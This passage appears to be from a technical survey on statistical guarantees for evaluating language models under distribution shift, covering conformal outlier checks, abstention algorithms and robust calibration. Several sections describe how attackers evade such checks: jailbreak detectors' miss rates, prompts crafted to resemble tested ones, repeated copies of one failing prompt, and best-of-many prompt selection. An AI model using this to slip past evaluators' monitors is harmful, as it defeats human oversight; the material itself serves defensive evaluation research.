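The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over test sets, as with coverage. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may be too weak for a company with only one test set. With 999 independent tested prompts and continuous scores, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, and about 7% of test sets give a rate above 1.5%. The paper proposes stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of test sets. With 1,000 tested inputs and a share of 90%, an ordinary p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%.

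### Checking many inputs at once

Suppose a check receives 9,900 ordinary prompts and 100 of an untested kind. If it wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary prompts, it produces about 99 false alarms. If it also flags 60 of the untested kind, about 62% of all flags are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected value of this share, which is called the false discovery rate.

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
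2. Choose the false discovery rate q that is acceptable, for example 10%.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Flag the k prompts with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

The procedure doesn't work for every kind of dependence between p-values, and conformal p-values are dependent because they share the same tested inputs. If the tested inputs happen to have high scores, every new prompt gets a larger p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that, under this positive dependence, the expected share of flags that are false still stays at or below q, on average over test sets.

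In the example, 999 tested prompts are too few because the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 100 new prompts score above every tested prompt, or a larger number have slightly higher p-values. With 99,999 tested prompts, 50 new prompts with p-values of 0.05% or less would be enough.

An evaluator may instead want to know whether the day's traffic as a whole is ordinary. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, gives too many false alarms here because the p-values all depend on the same test set, which makes the method's errors accumulate. For a large batch three times the size of the test set, Bates and colleagues calculate a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. For one test set in ten, the rate is about 72% or higher. They also derive a corrected version of Fisher's method.

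### Why accepting an input proves little

All of these guarantees concern ordinary prompts and don't limit how many unfamiliar prompts get through. In the earlier file example, requests to list files and requests to delete them had the same representation, so a check at 1% flags deletions no more often than listings. The check may never flag an untested kind of prompt if its activations lie close to the reference activations.

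Suppose 10% of new prompts are of untested kinds. If the check catches 90% of these, untested kinds make up about 1.1% of the accepted prompts. If it catches only 1%, they still make up about 10%. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share the check catches, and so doesn't know how often it would be wrong to conclude that the test results apply to an accepted prompt.

A limit on misses requires examples of what the check should catch. Two methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a language model) calibrate on different data because they limit different errors. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on prompts that don't produce hallucinations, and its theorem limits false alarms. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) calibrates only on hallucinated answers, to limit the share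 of hallucinations that the detector misses. To limit misses in the same way, a check for untested kinds of prompt would need a representative sample of every kind missing from the test, which nobody can collect.

### Outlier checks on language models

*SConU* (2025) computes conformal p-values from a language model's uncertainty about each question and removes questions whose uncertainty differs significantly from that of the calibration set. The paper reports that prediction sets for the remaining questions met their coverage targets. But because the check relies only on uncertainty, it can miss questions about unfamiliar subjects that the model answers wrongly but confidently.

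Activations offer more information. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses them to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, in order to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Its detector, FrameShield, measures how far the framing lies from a subspace built from harmless prompts and flags anything beyond the 95th percentile, so about 5% of similar harmless prompts should be flagged. The paper reports better detection on several language models, but the percentile doesn't determine how many jailbreaks the detector catches.

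The catch rate can vary a lot at the same false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts, including failed ones, which it isn't designed to catch. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) sets its alarm thresholds on streams of prompts from known sources, so that at most 1% of streams with no change of source raise an alarm, and measures detection of unseen sources separately. Reporting the two separately seems right, although good results on a few held-out sources don't bound the miss rate on the next one.

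### Bounding errors by abstaining

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that a guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift must either assume some structure or allow abstaining on some inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. The evaluator has n tested prompts marked pass or fail and a batch of n ungraded new prompts, which can come from any population. The theory assumes that a fixed rule from a known class of candidate rules determines which prompts fail.

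The VC dimension d measures the complexity of the class. It is the size of the largest set of prompts that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "the model fails on prompts longer than L words" have a VC dimension of 1. Linear rules based on nine features have a VC dimension of 10.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when a rule in the class fits the tests perfectly.

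1. Choose a rule h that fits all the tested prompts.
2. Among the rules that also fit all the tests, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new prompts not yet rejected.
3. If it disagrees on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, stop. Use h for the prompts that remain.
4. Otherwise, reject every prompt on which the two rules disagree and return to step 2.

Suppose the model passed all 999 tests and the class contains the length rules above. Then h can be the rule that the model never fails. If 80 of 999 new prompts are longer than every tested one, a rule that predicts failure on all 80 also fits the test results. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the algorithm rejects those 80 prompts because they make up 8% of the batch. If only 30 were longer, it would accept them all, since even 30 failures would be an error rate of 3%.

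The true rule fits all the tests, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so h can't be wrong on more than that share. The algorithm also never rejects a tested prompt, which implies that it rejects few ordinary new ones if the class is simple enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both the share of accepted errors and the share of ordinary prompts rejected are at most

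$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

This holds even if an adversary who knows the tests, the rule and the algorithm replaces any number of the new prompts. However, the bound shrinks more slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{d/n}$ rather than the $d/n$ that ordinary learning achieves without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do substantially better than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

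With 999 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 15% for d = 1 and 47% for d = 10. Reducing it to 5% for d = 10 requires about 145,000 tested prompts and as many new ones. But the bound can be very loose. In the length example with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the theory allows the algorithm to reject up to 44% of ordinary prompts, but an ordinary prompt has only about a 0.1% chance of being longer than all 999 tested ones.

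### Why the method needs a batch

An attacker who finds one prompt that the rule gets wrong can send that prompt thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, so a method that judges prompts one at a time either accepts them all or has to be strict enough to reject many harmless prompts. Judging the prompts as a batch makes the cluster of copies visible, and step 2 can find it if some rule that fits the tests disagrees with h on all the copies.

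Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary images. SelectiveNet is a neural network that learns when to abstain without seeing the new batch. It rejected 24% of this mixture, barely more than the 21% of ordinary images it rejected, and misclassified the adversarial images. The simplest unsupervised version of the new method trained a classifier to tell training images from new ones and rejected images that were clearly new. At a suitable cutoff, it had low error and rejected few ordinary images.

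Evaluators use the same type of classifier to estimate density ratios, and selective kernel mean matching also drops new inputs that the tests can't match. Here, however, the aim is to guarantee a limit on prediction errors under any shift in the inputs, which the simple classifier alone doesn't do.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner reject a whole batch of new inputs instead of single inputs. If the learner accepts the batch, its rule must have error at most $\varepsilon$ on the new population, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones, the learner must accept with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first requirement limits the harm from wrongly accepting a batch, which a conformal p-value can't do.

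One of their algorithms compares the average of each feature, and of each product of up to k features, between the new batch and the tested population. If any average differs too much, it rejects the batch. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the tests and uses its sign as the prediction. This works if the true rule lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on tested inputs. Matching averages ensure that these two polynomials are also close on the new inputs, so a fitted polynomial that predicts well on the tests also predicts well on the new inputs. Their proofs assume that tested inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and cover simple rules such as linear ones and decision trees. If the features are 4,096 activations, the algorithm must compare about 8 million averages for k = 2 and about 12 trillion for k = 4.

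If no rule is perfect, the error bound also includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the smallest combined error that any single rule in the class has on the tested and new populations. Klivans and colleagues show that a term like this is unavoidable. The algorithm would accept the batch in the file example. The rule "never fails" is wrong there for 1.5% of tested prompts and 25.5% of new ones, so $\lambda$ is 27%. The guarantee is still correct, but the evaluator can't tell how large $\lambda$ is without grading responses to the new prompts.

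Later work has removed some of the restrictions. The early algorithms could reject a batch after a tiny shift, but *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that are guaranteed to accept small shifts. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to some neural networks, but for a broad class of networks, its bound on running time grows exponentially with the width of the first layer and doubly exponentially with depth.

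*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to rejecting single inputs and gives faster algorithms for several classes. Its error bound includes the best rule's training error divided by the share of ordinary inputs the method may reject. If the best rule for the two populations combined is wrong on 1% of tested prompts, no other rule does better on those prompts, and the method may reject 5% of ordinary prompts, this part of the bound is (1% + 1%)/5% = 40%.

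### Which assumptions a language model meets

An evaluator can usually get the batch from logs of user prompts. The evaluator can also run the model on any prompt and grade the response, which is a real advantage in theory. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans and Patel, 2026) shows that learning linear rules with the option to reject inputs is computationally hard when the tested distribution is arbitrary, whether the learner rejects single inputs or whole batches. It is no longer hard if the learner can get the correct label for any input it chooses.

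The other assumptions are much less realistic. A language model that samples its words can pass and fail on the same prompt, so no fixed rule describes its failures. If it always gave the same response, a fixed rule would exist, but nobody has shown that it would belong to a simple class. The class of linear rules based on all 4,096 activations of one layer has a VC dimension of 4,097, so reducing $\varepsilon^*$ to 5% would take about 90 million tests. A rule based on a handful of features would need far fewer tests, but it would probably make errors even on the tested prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best available rule is wrong on 1% of prompts in both populations, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below about 3.5%.

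The model's behaviour on a given prompt must also stay the same, but live tools and model updates can change it. So for now, these results are more useful for designing a check than for calculating an error rate to publish.

### What abstaining costs

None of these methods is guaranteed to accept most new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share of new inputs rejected is at most the share of ordinary inputs rejected plus the total variation distance between the two populations. In the tool-use example this distance is 40 percentage points, so a method that rejects 1% of ordinary prompts may reject up to 41% of new ones. A second bound is tighter here, because no kind of prompt is more than five times as common after release, so the method rejects at most 5% of new prompts. This second bound does not apply to kinds of prompt that never appeared in the test.

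The error bound is also weak when the method rejects most prompts, because it limits errors as a share of all new prompts, including rejected ones. If the method rejects 90% of prompts and the bound is 5%, up to half of the accepted predictions may be wrong.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give abstention a price. A wrong prediction costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Their method chooses when to abstain by minimising the worst total cost under any rule that fits the tests. The expected cost per new input is at most

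$$c \cdot d_{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where P and Q are the tested and new populations. With 999 tests, d = 1 and c = 0.1, this is 6.3% in the tool-use example and 11.3% if the distance is 90 points. The second term shrinks at the faster d/n rate, but the first does not shrink with more tests.

Under a more general version of their bound, a changed mix of inputs need not cause extra abstentions if every kind of new input was reasonably common in the test. In the tool-use example, the abstention term can be dropped if the second term is multiplied by five, the largest density ratio. With 100,000 tests, this lowers the whole bound to about 0.2%.

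When inputs arrive one at a time, the method can't collect a batch first, but it can learn from the correct label revealed after each prediction. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies this setting when an adversary inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the results. If the distribution of ordinary inputs is known and d = 10, its method makes at most about 480 mistakes in a million rounds and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. If the distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, the best balance over T rounds is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ mistakes and as many abstentions on ordinary inputs. For the same d and number of rounds, that is roughly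 3,000 of each, ignoring constant factors.

This model assigns no penalty for abstaining on an inserted input. That assumption suits an attack, but not a product whose users have moved on to new tasks. If 90% of 10,000 daily prompts are unfamiliar, sending each one to a human means 9,000 reviews a day. Humans can instead grade a random sample of the responses to rejected prompts. Once the rejection rule is fixed, 59 graded responses are enough to set a separate threshold for that group at an alpha of 5%, as they were for the whole deployed mix.

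## Adversarial inputs within a stated limit

Guarantees based on abstention need a batch of new prompts and a simple rule that determines which prompts fail. An evaluator who lacks these can instead assume a limit on what an attacker can do, and raise the threshold enough to cover the worst case within that limit. The limit can apply to how much more common an input becomes, how far the whole distribution shifts, or how much the attacker alters a single input.

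### A limit on how much more common an input becomes

Suppose that no input is more than G times as likely after release as in the test, and that outcomes for a given input stay the same. The density ratio w is then at most G everywhere. For any threshold t,

$$Q(V > t) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{V > t\}\big] \le G \cdot P(V > t).$$

The equality is the usual reweighting, and the inequality comes from replacing each weight with the largest one. Conformal calibration keeps $P(V > t)$ at most alpha on average over test sets, so miscoverage after release is at most G times alpha.

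If G is 10, an accepted failure rate of 1% can become 10%. To keep the rate at 1% after release, the evaluator has to calibrate at 0.1%, which takes at least 999 tests instead of 99. In the tool-use example, G is 5 and alpha is 2%, so the bound is 10%. The actual rate is 5.5%. The rate reaches the bound only if every failure involves inputs that have become G times as common.

The inequality requires only the maximum of the density ratio, not an estimate of the ratio itself. It also holds against an attacker who sees the threshold before choosing the new mix, because it applies to every threshold separately.

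But an attacker who can send one fixed prompt makes G enormous. If the prompt makes up one in a billion of the test population and the attacker sends nothing else, G is a billion. If the prompt could never have appeared in the test, G is infinite. No better proof would help, because the model may fail on that prompt every time. (An attacker who only selects among unaltered inputs can be easier to bound.)

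### Worst-case changes of the whole distribution

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) limits the average of a function of the density ratio $w$, instead of the maximum of $w$. This average is an f-divergence, $\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]$, where $f$ is a convex function that is zero when $w$ equals 1. With $f(w) = \frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, it is half the variance of the density ratio in the test population. The method sets a threshold that is valid for every distribution whose divergence from the tested one is at most $\rho$. These distributions form a ball of radius $\rho$.

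If a share a of the test population exceeds a threshold, the worst distribution in the ball raises that share to at most

$$a + \sqrt{2\rho\,a(1-a)}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The change in the share is the covariance, in the test population, between the density ratio and the indicator of exceeding the threshold. The variance of the ratio is at most $2\rho$, and the variance of the indicator is $a(1-a)$.

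The evaluator finds the value of a for which this expression equals alpha, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction with a in place of alpha. For example, with $\rho$ at 0.01 and alpha at 5%, a is 2.7%, so with 999 tests the threshold is the 973rd smallest score instead of the 950th. If the true divergence is 0.04, the failure rate is at most 7.3%, so the guarantee weakens gradually when the radius is too small.

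Rare harms require many more tests. With the same radius and an alpha of 0.1%, a is about 0.0046%, so a finite threshold requires about 22,000 tests instead of 999. Larger shifts also weaken the guarantee. The divergence in the tool-use example is 0.89, so a threshold calibrated at 2% could be exceeded almost 21% of the time. This is about twice the bound from G, because the ball contains many distributions with ratios larger than 5.

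The ball limits changes in inputs and outcomes together, so it can cover cases where live tools make the model behave worse on identical prompts. However, *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that the method doesn't distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the outcomes for a given input. An evaluator who knows that only the inputs have changed therefore gets a higher threshold than necessary.

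The hardest part is choosing the radius. Cauchois and colleagues search the tested inputs for regions that have poor coverage and contain at least a chosen share of the data. They then pick a radius large enough to restore coverage in those regions. If the share is a third, a new population confined to one region has a density ratio of at most 3. They present this as a heuristic. The method can only find regions of poor coverage that already appear in the test data, and an attacker can choose inputs outside them.

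They tested the method on new versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The creators of the new versions had carefully repeated the original collection procedure, but even with this small change, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage. Its coverage averaged 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images, where the target was 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images, where the target was 90%. The robust method had higher coverage with all three search strategies they tried, and its prediction sets were not much larger. These shifts were accidental, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would perform against attacks.

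A divergence ball cannot cover an attack that uses a fixed prompt if that prompt could not appear in the test. The prompt's density ratio is infinite, which makes both G and the divergence infinite, even if attackers send only 1% of the traffic.

### Allowing a share of inputs to be anything

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball that can contain such attacks. It has two parameters. Starting from the tested distribution, every input and its outcome can move by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and then a share $\rho$ of them can be replaced by anything at all. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, the worst-case threshold is

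$$\text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\rho) + k\varepsilon,$$

apart from a small correction for the number of tests. The replaced share raises the quantile level, and the small movements raise the threshold itself.

Suppose attackers send at most 1% of prompts and everyone else's prompts resemble the tested ones. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\varepsilon$ at zero and alpha at 5%, the evaluator sets the threshold at the 961st smallest of 999 scores instead of the 950th. On average, at most 5% of all prompts will then score above the threshold, whatever the attackers send. The bounded-ratio inequality would be useless here, because attackers could send a prompt that had a one-in-a-billion probability in the test, which would make G about 10 million.

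If $\rho$ is as large as $\alpha$, the threshold becomes trivial. An evaluator who accepts a failure rate of 0.1% can't cover attackers who send 1% of the traffic, since they could make the system fail on all of their prompts. The 5% guarantee above also applies to the traffic as a whole, so it can hold even if every attack succeeds.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the original guarantee from one that holds on average over test sets to one that holds with high probability for a particular test set. *When Environments Shift* (2026) presents the corrections for divergence balls and Lévy-Prokhorov balls side by side, for use in safe planning.

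In experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to every pixel and changed up to 5% of the labels. Their method met its 90% coverage target in every setting, while the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further as the changes grew. But they set k to 2 by hand, because a value estimated from the data gave a very loose bound. The theorem doesn't apply if the score can change faster than this k allows.

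On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, sets of about 7 of the 182 species could reach 90% coverage. The researchers found suitable pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ by measuring coverage on labelled photographs from the new locations, and they leave estimating these parameters automatically to future work. An evaluator with that many labels from deployment could calibrate on them directly.

### Inputs altered within a fixed distance

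Robust conformal prediction assumes that each new input comes from the tested population and that an attacker then changes it by a distance of at most $r$. For images, this distance is usually the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The prediction set must contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

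The main task is to bound how far the change can move the score. Call this bound M. The original image's score for its true label is at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the altered image's score is at or below the threshold plus M with at least the same probability. For most neural networks, though, a tiny change to an image can move the score a lot, so the method first has to make the score less sensitive to small changes.

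Gendler and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, using randomised smoothing. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the score the approach uses.

1. Choose a score between 0 and 1, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
2. Average the score over the noisy copies of the image, and call the result m.
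3. Convert m to $z = \Phi^{-1}(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. Compute the conformal threshold from the z-values of the tested images.
5. For a new image that an attacker may have altered, include every label whose z-value is at most the threshold plus $r/\sigma$.

Step 5 works because a change of length r can move z by at most $r/\sigma$, however the network behaves. The noisy copies of the original and altered images form two bell-shaped clouds whose centres are a distance r apart. Of all possible scores that average m over the original's cloud, the one whose average rises most on the other cloud is 1 on one side of a plane perpendicular to the line between the centres, and 0 on the other. The altered image is $r/\sigma$ standard deviations further than the original toward the side where the score is 1, so the average rises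 from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z + r/\sigma)$.

For example, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and r at 0.25, z can move by 0.5. An average score of 10% can then rise to 21.7%, and one of 50% to 69.1%. More noise reduces this movement but also hides detail in the image, which makes the prediction sets larger.

Nobody can compute the average over all noisy copies exactly, so the software estimates it from a sample. According to Massena and colleagues, the original method made no correction for the sampling error, and Yan and colleagues added one in 2024. Methods with this correction have typically needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to keep the prediction sets reasonably small.

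### Faster methods from 2025

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, count the noisy copies of an image whose score for a label is at or below a cutoff, instead of averaging the scores. Suppose a label passes when at least 60% of the copies meet the cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that, for 999 tested images and an alpha of 5%, the true label passes for at least 950. An attack with $r/\sigma$ at 0.5 cannot reduce a 60% share below 40%, so for new images the method accepts any label that reaches 40%. The same calculation applies to every image and label, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each tested or new image. Counts also have tighter confidence limits than averages, so the method needs fewer noisy copies, about 150 per image on CIFAR-10.

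Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use one noisy copy of each image. They run ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy copies and bound the coverage itself instead of each score. If coverage without an attack is at least $1-\alpha'$, then coverage under attack is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha') - r/\sigma\big).$$

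When $r/\sigma$ is 0.5, calibrating for 1.6% miscoverage keeps the miscoverage rate under attack at or below 5%. For a target of 0.1%, the evaluator has to calibrate for about 0.017%, which takes about 6,000 tests. If $r/\sigma$ is 1, the same 0.1% target takes about 46,000 tests.

Coverage here is an average over the random noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the software has to draw the noise after the attacker has committed to an input. With the earlier smoothing methods, if the prediction set for the original image contains the true label, the set for the altered image does too.

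Massena and colleagues avoid noise by using networks designed to limit how much the output can change as the input changes. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack of size at most r can move it by at most Lr, and the method adds this amount to the threshold. The bound takes almost no extra computation, but the method needs a network with a small, known L, which usually means training one for the purpose.

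Their paper also shows how to audit ordinary prediction sets without enlarging them. Using separate labelled images, the auditor counts how often the true label would stay in the prediction set after the worst possible change to the image. This count gives a lower limit on coverage under attack that holds, with a chosen confidence, for all attack sizes at once. The images must be separate to avoid an error similar to overfitting, which Massena and colleagues found in an earlier guarantee of this kind by Gendler and colleagues.

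Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the tested images and calibrate on the attacked versions. If the later attack has the same strength, tested and new images are exchangeable again. If the strength is unknown, they aim to keep coverage within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%, over a range of strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack shifts that range to higher strengths without widening it. Their theory is an approximation for small attacks, and their experiments use an attack that takes one step along the gradient. A stronger search for bad inputs could push coverage below the band.

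| Method | Guarantee | Computation | Prediction sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single binary certificate | Any change up to r | About 150 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image | Smaller than those of earlier smoothing methods |
| Single noisy sample | Any change up to r, on average over the noise | One noisy copy per image | Similar to those of the binary certificate with 70 to 110 copies |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Any change up to r | Almost the same as ordinary conformal prediction | Smaller than those of earlier methods, on datasets up to ImageNet |
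| Calibration on attacked images | Approximate, for attacks like the one used | One attack per tested image | Smaller if the network was also trained on attacked images |

The papers differ on which approach gives the smallest sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that smoothing gives smaller sets than deterministic methods, while Massena and colleagues report that their deterministic method beats the previous best results. Set size also depends on the network's accuracy, so a fair comparison would have to account for any accuracy lost by using a specially designed network.

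Some attackers may want to make the prediction sets too large to be useful, instead of making them miss the correct answer. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, built an attack that enlarges the sets without knowing the defender's alpha, and trained networks to resist it. None of the coverage guarantees above limits how much an attack can enlarge the sets.

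### Why these guarantees fit prompts poorly

An image keeps its true label when an attacker changes a few pixels slightly. But the outcome of a language-model test is the model's response, which can change completely when the prompt changes. A guarantee for altered prompts therefore needs a bound on how much worse the response can get. Smoothing could supply this bound, but only for a system that always adds noise to the prompt before the model answers.

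Distance is also a poor description of what attackers do to text. A request to list files and one to delete them can differ by a single word, while a polite rewording of either may share almost no words with the original. A small ball around the original request would therefore contain the dangerous change and miss the harmless one. Angell and colleagues found that rewordings can substantially change the probability of harm, so attackers can use them too.

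Exact bounds for limited word replacements are possible. Suppose the system blanks out words at random, keeping each one with probability q, and the attacker replaces at most k words. The shortened versions of the original and altered prompts are identical unless at least one replaced word survives. The attack can therefore raise the failure rate by at most

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If the system keeps 10% of the words and the attacker replaces three, the increase is up to 27 percentage points. To limit the increase to one point, the system could keep only about 0.33% of the words. That is about one word of a 300-word prompt, and the model could do almost nothing useful with so little text.

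Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method also works for inputs made of zeros and ones, with separate limits on how many zeros and how many ones an attacker can flip. A list recording which words a prompt contains would fit this format. But the list ignores word order, and a full rewording would flip more entries than the limits allow. No conformal guarantee against arbitrary rewordings seems to exist yet, although a search could have missed one.

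An evaluator can get an exact guarantee by listing the allowed rewordings. A fixed rule produces R(x), the set of all versions of prompt x that the guarantee should cover. The evaluator scores each tested prompt by the worst response to any version in R(x), then computes the threshold as usual. These worst scores are exchangeable, so the response to the next user's prompt scores within the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whichever allowed version an attacker picks. This method needs no distance measure between prompts and no knowledge of the model's internals, but the sets quickly become too large to test. A prompt with ten replaceable words and five options for each has nearly 10 million versions.

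Sampling rewordings makes this feasible but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the evaluator scores each of 999 prompts by the worst of 20 machine-generated rewordings, which takes 19,980 responses. The threshold then covers the worst of 20 new rewordings from the same generator. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who tries 1,000 rewordings or has a better generator. Calibration on attacked images has the same limitation.

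Smoothing also works mathematically when distance is measured between activations instead of by counting words. An evaluator could add noise to one layer and bound how the rest of the network responds to any change up to r in that layer's activations. But the evaluator still wouldn't know from the bound which texts produce activations within that radius. A harmless rewording may fall outside it while a dangerous request falls inside. In the earlier file example, requests to list and delete files had the same representation, so even a radius of zero included both.

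The evaluator also never sees the original of an altered prompt, so can't measure how far the prompt has moved. Any claim that attacks stay within r must be based on attacks that have been tried, and untried ones may go further. The noise may also be large enough to make a language model produce nonsense if the model never trained with such noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 64 times $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is twice r, that is 128 times the largest change the noise protects against.

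### Prompts crafted to resemble tested ones

Researchers have crafted inputs that pass checks based on activation similarity. This undermines similarity weights, because an attacker can craft a prompt whose threshold comes from tested prompts unrelated to the harm it causes.

Suppose a crafted prompt's activations lie close to those of 199 harmless test prompts, each with a weight near 1, and all 199 scored 0. The new prompt's share at infinity is 1/200, so at an alpha of 5% the threshold is 0. The crafted prompt may still produce a severe response every time. The fixed-weight bound of Barber and colleagues remains correct, but it allows for a loss of coverage of up to 99.5 percentage points, because the score distributions of the crafted and harmless prompts can be completely different.

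Estimated density ratios can fail in the same way, because they indicate good overlap when the classifier can't distinguish crafted prompts from tested ones, as in the file example. A large distance from the tested prompts is still a good reason not to extend the results, but when attackers can craft prompts to be close to the tested ones, closeness is weak evidence that the results apply.

An evaluator who expects such attacks can calibrate for a share $\rho$ of arbitrary prompts, as in the Lévy-Prokhorov method. The evaluator can then check that share by grading responses to randomly sampled traffic. If crafted prompts always cause harm and make up 1% of the traffic, the evaluator needs to grade about 300 responses for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If they make up 0.01%, the evaluator needs to grade about 30,000.

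## Inputs selected strategically

An attacker doesn't have to alter a prompt to get past a threshold, because careful choice among ordinary prompts can be enough. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts lead to a response above the threshold. A user draws 100 prompts independently, tries them all and uses the one with the worst response. That response stays within the threshold only if all 100 do, so the failure rate for selected prompts is

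$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} = 63.4\%.$$

The selected prompts all come from the tested population, so a check for unfamiliar inputs may find nothing wrong with them.

This kind of selection obeys the bounded-ratio inequality with G = 100. The selected prompt-response pair can have a given property only if at least one of the 100 pairs has it, and the probability of that is at most 100 times the probability for a single pair. This holds even when the user chooses after seeing the responses. Here the bound on the failure rate is 100%, well above 63%, because batches with two failures are counted twice. The bound is almost exact when failures are rare. If 0.01% of ordinary prompts fail, the bound is 1% and the true rate is 0.995%.

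An evaluator who knows the number of attempts can adjust the threshold for it. To keep the failure rate at 5% for the worst of 100 prompts, the evaluator needs a threshold that at most 0.051% of ordinary prompts exceed, which takes at least 1,950 tests. The bounded-ratio inequality would require 1,999. But evaluators rarely know the number of attempts, and a script that tries 1,000 prompts raises the failure rate in the example to 99.996%.

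### Known selection rules

Sometimes the evaluator knows exactly how inputs are selected, as when a red-teaming program chooses its next prompt with a model trained on the results so far. Ordinary density-ratio weights don't cover this case, because the proof that they work assumes that the new input is independent of the tested ones.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift. The distribution of the new input can depend in any way on the tested inputs and their outcomes, but not on their order. The distribution of outcomes for any given input must stay the same.

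To see how the weights work, suppose a program sends a model a file request that is equally likely to be a listing or a deletion request. If the model passes, the program picks the next request the same way. If the model fails, the program picks the same kind of request again with probability 90%. In this example, the model passed the first request, which was a listing request, and the second is a deletion request whose result is unknown.

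If the deletion request fails, the probability of choosing the two requests in the order that occurred is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of choosing them in the reverse order, with listing chosen after deletion failed, is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The model's chances of passing and failing are the same in both orders, so they cancel. Given the two requests and their results, the deletion request has a 0.25/0.30, or 83%, chance of being the new one. If it passes instead, both orders have probability 0.25 and the chance is 50%.

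The weights depend on the unknown result, so the method computes them separately for each candidate outcome y. For tested input i and new input x, the weight is

$$w_i^y \propto \frac{\tilde p\big(X_i;\ \text{the tests with pair } i \text{ replaced by } (x,y)\big)}{p(X_i)},$$

where $p$ is the density of tested inputs and $\tilde p$ is the density that the selection rule would produce from the modified data. The prediction set contains every y whose score is at or below the weighted quantile. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any number of tests, provided that the rule never selects an input that could not have appeared in the test.

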